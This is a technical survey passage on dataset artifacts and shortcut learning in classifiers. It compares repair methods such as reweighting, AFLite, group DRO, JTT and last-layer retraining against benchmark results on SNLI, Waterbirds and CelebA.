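On CIFAR-10, the random-target network scored between 21% and 23% on the filtered images. Leakage could explain this, since Goh's linear classifier reached about the same accuracy from leaked features alone. The fixed-target network scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, slightly above the 10% expected by chance. Springer and colleagues argue that even this small margin is informative, because the visible features should have pushed the score below chance. On the nine ImageNet classes, the fixed-target network scored 22% to 24%, about twice the 11.1% they give as chance, but a network could also exceed that figure by predicting "dog" often. The results make some overlap likely but don't show how much of the non-robust information it covers. Another possible explanation, given Crawford and colleagues' finding, is that the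 filtering left some non-robust features in the test images.

The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, called for a theory of the artifacts that deep learning produces. Buckner uses "artifacts" to mean patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world, which differ from the dataset artifacts defined earlier. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, though the horn itself hasn't changed. Someone who knows the cause can still use the drop to estimate the train's speed. Similarly, a network's non-robust features might predict the label because of how the network transforms images.

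The features that these perturbations exploit might also be real patterns that people can't perceive. Buckner's example is protein folding, where neural networks have predicted structures better than models based on principles that people understand. Human perception is therefore a poor test of whether a pattern is real. Predictive success on one dataset isn't enough either, since an artifact of that dataset would also predict well on it.

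Whether a feature is robust and whether it is an artifact are separate questions, as some hypothetical examples show.

| | Belongs to the task | Comes from how the data were made |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust** | the outline of a cat | a large watermark on the cat photographs |
| **Non-robust** | the fine texture of its fur | faint noise from the camera used for cats |

To check whether a perturbation reveals a dataset artifact, a tester can first try it on newly trained networks, preferably with different architectures. If it fools only the original network, it is evidence about that network, not the dataset. If it also fools the new networks, they may all rely on the same feature of the data.

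The fixed-target experiment gives stronger evidence. If a new network trained on the relabelled images does better than chance on unperturbed images, the perturbations contain a pattern that predicts labels in the benchmark distribution. The pattern is probably an artifact only if its link to the label depends on how the data were collected. A tester could check this by scoring the network on images of the same classes from other cameras or websites. A fall to chance accuracy would point to an artifact, especially if the tester could trace the pattern to a particular camera or processing step.

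Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, where the fixed-target network scored 44% and the random-target one 55%. The features were therefore useful beyond the original test images, though they could still be artifacts that both versions share.

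## Removing artifacts from data and shortcuts from models

Developers who detect an artifact can change the data so that the artifact no longer predicts the label, or change the training so that the model relies on it less. The choice of method depends on whether they know what the artifact is and can label individual items for it. For example, if they know that backgrounds predict the type of bird, they can record whether each photograph shows water or land. They can't label items this way if they know only that a hypothesis-only classifier scores 70%.

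Whether to delete data also depends on what it is for. Deleting half the items may make a benchmark's score more meaningful, but a developer who needs a working classifier may lose more from the missing data than they gain from removing the artifacts.

### Balancing a cue across labels

The most direct repair is to make the cue equally common under every label. Suppose 300 hypotheses contain the word "no", of which 240 are contradictions, 30 are entailments and 30 are neutral. The designers could add 210 entailments and 210 neutral hypotheses containing "no", or delete 210 of the contradictions. Adding items is expensive, and deleting them discards 70% of the examples that contain the word.

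*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives VQA2.0, a set of questions about photographs, as an example of balancing a dataset by adding items. Its makers took each question from an earlier version and added a second photograph for which the answer is different. A model that ignores the photographs can then answer correctly for at most one of the two.

Weights can balance a cue without adding or deleting anything. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, gave each training item with hypothesis $h$ and label $y$ the weight

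$$w = \frac{1}{P(y\mid h)},$$

where $P(y\mid h)$ is the probability of the label given the hypothesis alone. In the example, each contradiction with "no" gets a weight of $1/0.8 = 1.25$ and each of the other items gets $1/0.1 = 10$, so every label has a total weight of 300. Nobody has to list the words responsible, because a hypothesis-only classifier estimates the probabilities.

When the probability is low, small errors in those estimates change the weight a lot. An item with a probability of 0.01 should get a weight of 100, but an estimate of 0.02 would halve that weight. Zhang and colleagues therefore used $w = 1/[(1-\varepsilon)P(y\mid h)+\varepsilon]$, which caps the weight at $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, contradictions would still hold 48% of the total weight among hypotheses containing "no", down from 80% before weighting.

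They trained DIIN, one of the NLI models Gururangan and colleagues had tested, both with and without the weights. SICK and JOCI are useful outside tests because nobody wrote their hypotheses to fit a given label.

| Training data and weights | Own test set | Hard items | SICK | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, no weights | 87.0% | 73.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| SNLI, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 78.9% | 75.4% | 52.7% | 46.2% |
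| SNLI, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 83.6% | 76.0% | 53.5% | 47.8% |
| MultiNLI, no weights | 76.2% | 66.2% | 56.7% | 41.2% |
| MultiNLI, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ | 66.7% | 62.2% | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| MultiNLI, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 71.5% | 66.1% | 58.4% | 48.8% |

The largest gain was on JOCI after training on MultiNLI, whose artifacts point towards wrong answers on JOCI. The gains on SICK are under two points and could be due to chance. The weaker correction ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) did better than the stronger one ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) in every column, although it left much of the artifact in place. It reduced a hypothesis-only model's AUC on SNLI from 0.85 to only 0.77, while the stronger correction reduced it to 0.53. The stronger correction may have done worse because its very uneven weights made training less stable, or because the hypotheses contain some information worth keeping.

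### Deleting the easy items

Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting every item a hypothesis-only classifier gets right can create a new artifact. If the designers delete all 240 contradictions containing "no", the remaining 60 hypotheses with the word are half entailments and half neutral. A classifier can then use "no" to rule out contradiction, so its guesses on those 60 will be right half the time instead of a third.

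Deletion can also remove examples of the reasoning that the task is meant to teach. The word "animal" signals many of SNLI's entailments, but a model still has to learn that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing artifacts across the labels instead. They also proposed trying different instructions for workers, or having a program flag overused strategies while the workers write.

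### Filtering with AFLite

AFLite deletes predictable items in small batches and checks the remaining data after each batch. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced the method along with a large set of commonsense puzzles. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested it more widely.

1. Train a model on a small sample of the data (10% for SNLI), use it to convert every other item into a list of numbers, and discard the sample.
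2. Split the remaining items at random into a training part of fixed size and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier on the first part and record its predictions on the second.
3. Repeat step 2 with many random splits.
4. Give each item $i$ a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were right:

$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{\text{correct held-out predictions for } i}{\text{all held-out predictions for } i}.$$

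5. Delete up to $k$ items with the highest scores, ignoring any item whose score is below a threshold $\tau$.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when fewer than $k$ items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

Rechecking should limit the problem with "no". As the program deletes contradictions containing the word, "no" becomes a weaker sign of contradiction. The remaining contradictions with "no" become harder to predict, so the program is less likely to delete them.

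The table shows the results on SNLI. Le Bras and colleagues used RoBERTa features for the filtering and included a random sample of the same size as a control.

| | All 550,000 training items | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Part of the 30-point fall was to be expected, because the filter used RoBERTa's own features to find items that a classifier would get wrong. On data filtered with features from ESIM, an older network, RoBERTa scored 78.9% and people 82.3%. RoBERTa had scored higher than people on the unfiltered data, so this result is fairer evidence that its original score overstated its ability. People also did worse after filtering, so the method probably removes clear items and leaves ambiguous or mislabelled ones.

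A better check is whether training on filtered data improves results on other tests. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI less severely, to 182,000 items, and tested RoBERTa on the parts of HANS where the suspected shortcuts give the wrong answer.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
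| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Training on the filtered set gave higher accuracy than training on the full one, with a third of the data, though accuracy on two of the test's three parts stayed below 50%. On other NLI tests the differences were small and went in both directions. For images, filtering worked better than random selection but worse than using all the data. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, a network scored 10.4% after training on a filtered 40% of ImageNet, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on all of it.

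### Pruning VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues adapted the loop for benchmarks that are supposed to require an image or video. Their classifier sees only the question and answer options, and the program deletes questions that a model can answer from that text alone. To make VSI-Bench-Debiased, however, they used filters written by hand for each question type. One filter targeted objects whose size was close to the average for their category. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

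The table gives the scores of LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, before and after fine-tuning on questions made with the benchmark's templates.

| | Original, with video | Original, blind | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |

The fine-tuned model's blind score fell by 12.7 points and its score with the videos fell by 8.4, so the gap between them grew from 12.4 to 16.7. Deleting 54% of the questions at random left the average gap at 12.4, so the increase came from which questions were removed. The automatic loop, run within each question type at the same removal rate, gave gaps of 14.1 to 14.7. The handwritten filters did better, perhaps because their writers already knew which answer patterns to target.

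The new benchmark also tests a different mix of skills. The filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released it as a separate test, not a replacement. They didn't repeat the Test-set Stress-Test on the remaining questions, so the pruning may have left or created patterns that a text-only model could learn. Fine-tuning raised the blind score from 20.3 to 32.0, which shows that some still exist.

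### How far balancing can go

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that removing every misleading correlation is neither possible nor desirable. They start with four training examples for a sentiment classifier:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Suppose a sentiment dataset labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "not good" and "very bad" as negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the answer. A model could learn what "not" does, but it could also memorise the four pairs. If it has learned that "very good" means positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. To prevent this, the dataset's designers would have to balance pairs of words, and then longer phrases for the same reason. If they balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, nothing in the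 text would predict the label and a model could learn nothing.

That endpoint is extreme, because if the text determines the label, the designers could reach it only by adding wrong labels or deleting everything. Still, the argument shows that a useful definition of an artifact has to exclude some correlations, which Eisenstein also concluded from his toy grammar.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's second objection, which matters more in practice, is that balancing can also remove useful defaults. Readers fill gaps in a text by assuming, for example, that a person who receives a gift is happy and that an elephant is taller than a zebra, unless the context indicates otherwise. A dataset in which half of the gifts caused misery would stop a model from relying on gifts as a cue, but also from making a sensible guess when the text gives no other information. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend richer contexts,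 and models that can decline to answer or ask for clarification. They accept that balancing removes some harmful correlations and can improve generalisation.

Stronger models may also find whatever cues remain after filtering. Schwartz and Stanovsky list filtered benchmarks that models soon mastered. The best score rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande, both within a year or two. The scores alone don't show how much of the improvement came from better language understanding and how much from subtler cues.

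### Examples written to defeat a shortcut

Designers can also collect new examples that a current model gets wrong. Adversarial NLI (ANLI) used this method in 2019. Workers saw a premise and a target label, then wrote a hypothesis meant to fool a model, and other people checked the labels. The designers then trained a stronger model and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. The method discourages familiar artifacts because a writer who relies on "nobody" for contradictions will rarely fool a model that has learned to associate the word with that label.

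Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI and then on the training data from each ANLI round. It scored 58.5%, 48.3% and 50.1% on the three rounds, against about a third for guessing. Starting from filtered SNLI raised these scores to 65.1%, 49.1% and 52.8%. Low ANLI scores need careful interpretation because the collection process selected items that exploited the weaknesses of particular models. People trying to fool a model can also fall into new habits, such as writing puzzles about numbers.

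Counterfactual edits are more controlled. As with a contrast set, an editor changes an item just enough to change its label, but developers then train models on both versions. Most incidental words appear in both versions, so they no longer predict the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton popularised the method in 2020 with edited film reviews and NLI items, and found that models trained on both versions relied less on incidental words.

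Later results were mixed. Huang, Liu and Bowman found in 2020 that models trained on edited SNLI data generalised no better than models trained on the same amount of unedited data. Joshi and He later suggested that this happens because editors tend to change the same few kinds of phrase, so a model can learn to depend on those phrases and ignore other valid evidence. Edits are therefore likely to help most when they change the label in many different ways.

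### Training for the worst group

If every training item has a label for the cue, the developer can leave the data alone and change the objective. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $n_g$ is the number of training items in group $g$. Sagawa and colleagues used an algorithm that keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high.

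The earlier logistic regression example shows why this can work. Ordinary training gave the cue an initial gradient of 1.2 because the cue was helpful in 90% of the items. If the helpful and misleading groups count equally, the initial gradient is $\tfrac12 \times 3 \times (0.5 - 0.5) = 0$. The two groups then always have the same margin, so the cue's weight stays at zero.

Group DRO can fail when a large neural network memorises the rare group. Once the loss is close to zero on every training item, no group stands out as the worst. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with a strong penalty on large weights or with early stopping. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new items.

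| | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The same restrictions that hurt ordinary training made group DRO work. A restricted network can't fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points on Waterbirds and 2.8 points on CelebA. On MultiNLI it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%.

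A small group also tends to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, this gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is chosen by tuning. The added term for the 56 waterbirds on land would then be about eight times as large as the one for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

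*Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites earlier work suggesting that simpler methods can also improve accuracy on small groups. Developers can cut large classes down or sample all classes equally, then train as usual.

### Training without a label for every group

*Just Train Twice* (2021) proposed a method (JTT) for developers who can't label every training item for the cue. They train a first model in the ordinary way, with some regularisation, and collect the training items it gets wrong. They then train a second model with more weight on those items. If the first model relied on a shortcut, its mistakes should include many items where the cue is misleading.

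The first model has to misclassify some training items. Sagawa and colleagues' standard networks fitted nearly all of theirs, which would leave almost nothing to upweight. Their early-stopped Waterbirds network was wrong on 13.8% of the training images, or about 660. If its worst group was waterbirds on land, about 52 of those mistakes came from that group. The group would then make up 8% of the mistakes but only 1.2% of the training set, so upweighting the mistakes would help. But it would also upweight hundreds of other images, including any with wrong labels.

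The method still needs some group labels, because developers have to choose its settings. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) point out in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that developers tune JTT and similar methods on a validation set in which the rare groups are well represented.

Developers who know an artifact well enough to build a classifier from it can subtract that classifier's contribution. Le Bras and colleagues describe two versions of this method from 2019. In one, a model first learns from the biased features alone, and a second model learns what the first fails to explain. In the other, developers combine the biased classifier with a more general one in an ensemble. They commonly multiply the two classifiers' probabilities during training and drop the biased classifier afterwards.

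If the biased classifier gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 for each of the 300 hypotheses containing "no" from the earlier example, the combined prediction is also 0.8 before the main model has learned anything. Each of the 240 contradictions then pushes the main model towards linking "no" with contradiction by $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, a total of 48. Each of the other 60 items pushes the other way by 0.8, also a total of 48. The pushes cancel, so there is no net push towards learning the link. In ordinary training, which starts with equal probabilities for the three labels, the net push would be $240 \times \tfrac23 - 60 \times \tfrac13 = 140$.

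The cancellation depends on the biased classifier capturing the artifact and nothing else. A hypothesis-only classifier might also learn something legitimate about judges or dogs, which would weaken the training signal for the main model to learn it too.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether networks that rely on a shortcut fail to learn the intended feature or learn it but give it too little weight. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. They then tested the networks on ordinary images and on images of birds on a plain grey background.

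| Birds on their usual background in training | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without any images of birds on the wrong background could classify birds well once the background was removed. It had learned the features needed to classify them, but its last layer gave the background enough weight to override those features.

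Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), which keeps the trained network and replaces only the last layer. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the new layer as a logistic regression on the network's features, fitted to a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. The developer needs group labels only for that dataset, and fitting the layer is quick. Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out data worked much better than reusing the training images.

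DFR can't recover a feature that the network has discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested it on images with a simple handwritten digit above a harder picture. Shah and colleagues had found that networks trained on similar images used only the digit. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could classify the harder picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit always matched the label, this still worked fairly well if the harder picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck.

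Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, noted that networks sometimes discard important attributes in their later layers. They retrained the classifier on selected features from all layers and reported significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Comparisons on the same data

In *Association Restoration Test*, Lu and Ji (2026) ran several of these methods, each with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs.

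| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8% | 36.7% |
| JTT | 30.3% | 78.5% |
| Retraining the whole network on balanced groups | 50.3% | 80.6% |
| Group DRO | 64.0% | 82.6% |
| DFR | 81.3% | 81.7% |

DFR scored far higher than the other three repairs on Waterbirds, but all four were within about four points of each other on CelebA. Scores are hard to compare between papers because results for ordinary training vary so much. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, 73.8% on Kirichenko and colleagues' regenerated version of Waterbirds and 11.8% in this comparison. These differences are larger than many of the gains reported for new methods.

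Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the benchmarks give conflicting results, with the best methods on one doing poorly on another. They concluded that some benchmarks don't measure the methods meaningfully and that several methods aren't robust enough for widespread use. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. JTT would look like a reasonable choice for data resembling CelebA, but on Waterbirds its accuracy on the worst group was below 50%.

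### Repairs that strengthen another shortcut

Most of these benchmarks have one planted or known cue, but real data can have several. Li and colleagues (2023) built a set of car pictures in which both the background and a nearby object predicted the type of car. They found that methods for reducing reliance on one cue often increased reliance on the other, and called this a "Whac-A-Mole dilemma."

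Gradient starvation may explain why. When a repair removes the cue that was suppressing the learning of weaker features, the next feature the model learns may be another cue. Balancing the groups by background does not prevent this if the nearby object still predicts the label. The model might even score better on the groups the developer defined. A developer who repairs one shortcut should therefore test again for others, including cues that seemed to have no effect on the original model.

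### Repairs with very little data

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested repairs under conditions closer to those in medicine. For four of their five image datasets, they used only 800 training and 200 validation images. The smallest groups had 8 images for training and 2 for validation.

Two validation images from the rare group are too few to choose between models. Suppose one model is right on 70% of images in that group and another on 50%. If their mistakes are independent, the better model will score higher on the two images only 47% of the time. Delzer and Bender found that this scarcity made the choice of models and settings unreliable. The smallest group also limits how many images DFR can use from every other group.

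They also tried to find the groups automatically, using Lapuschkin and colleagues' method for grouping attribution maps. The method worked poorly when the features were complex or the rare groups were very small.

Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and DFR. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which creates examples for the rare groups:

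1. A program changes each image just enough for the biased model to change its answer.
2. A teacher, normally a human expert, decides whether the correct label has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, the model was responding to a shortcut, and the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the model and can repeat the process.

CFKD creates the missing combinations of cue and label, so it can work even when the cue matches the label in every training image. Group DRO and DFR have no counterexamples to use in that case. The ranking needs independent confirmation because Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also helped to devise CFKD. The method depends on the teacher's judgement, and experts might not recognise every relevant change in a medical image.

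### Restoring a removed shortcut

Worst-group accuracy can improve while the network still represents the cue. After Lu and Ji applied the various repairs to Waterbirds networks, a simple classifier could still identify the background from the networks' internal features. Its accuracy within each bird type averaged 84.6%, compared with 85.0% after ordinary training. This alone isn't a fault, because the last layer might ignore the information.

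Their test, which they published in July 2026, checks whether the last layer still responds to it. For each class, they find the direction $u$ in the network's features that best separates the two values of the cue. They then exaggerate each item's position along that direction and pass the result to the original last layer:

$$h' = h + \beta\,\big[u\cdot(h-\mu)\big]\,u.$$

Here $h$ is the item's feature vector, $\mu$ is the average for its class and $u$ has length 1. Setting $\beta = 2$ triples the item's distance along $u$ from the class average.

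On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by 23.7 points for group DRO, 24.5 for DFR and 26.8 for JTT, but by only 2.7 for the network retrained on balanced groups. Random directions had almost no effect. The first three methods had therefore left a link between gender and hair colour that a stronger cue could activate.

The size of the effect in practice is less clear, because ordinary photographs may not produce features like these and the test uses each item's true label to choose the direction. The drops are also hard to compare when the starting points differ. Ordinary training lost only 7.3 points on Waterbirds, but it could have lost at most 11.8.

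Some of the preprint's figures can't be right. With two classes, every mistake on an image with a misleading cue follows the shortcut, so the rate of such mistakes can't exceed 100% minus the worst-group accuracy. Yet the figures for DFR on Waterbirds after the exaggeration imply a worst-group accuracy of 72.1%, which would limit the shortcut rate to 27.9%, and a shortcut rate of 55.4%. On CelebA, the figures for group DRO, DFR and JTT are within the limit, but those for the network retrained on balanced groups imply a worst-group accuracy of 77.9% and a shortcut rate of 25.1%, above the limit of 22.1%. That network's small fall is therefore an unreliable point of comparison, and the study needs replication before anyone uses it to rank the methods.

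### Choosing a repair

The table assumes that the developer can test the repair on items where the cue is absent or reversed. Without such items, a change in the original benchmark score would not show whether the repair had worked.

| Situation | Repair to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The artifact is known and data collection is still under way | Change the instructions and balance the cue across labels | Writers develop new habits |
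| The artifact is known and every training item has a group label | Group DRO with strong regularisation | Reliance shifts to another cue |
| The artifact is known, but only a small balanced set has group labels | Retrain the last layer | The network may have discarded the intended feature |
| A simple classifier captures the artifact, but nobody can label each item for it | Item weights or a bias-only model | Useful information disappears with the artifact |
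| The artifact is unknown and the aim is a better classifier | Upweight a first model's errors | Hard and mislabelled items also gain weight |
| The artifact is unknown and the aim is a harder benchmark | AFLite, with random deletion and human accuracy as controls | Ambiguous items and new cues remain |
| The cue matches the label in almost every item | Collect, edit or generate items with the cue reversed | The new items cover too few kinds of change |
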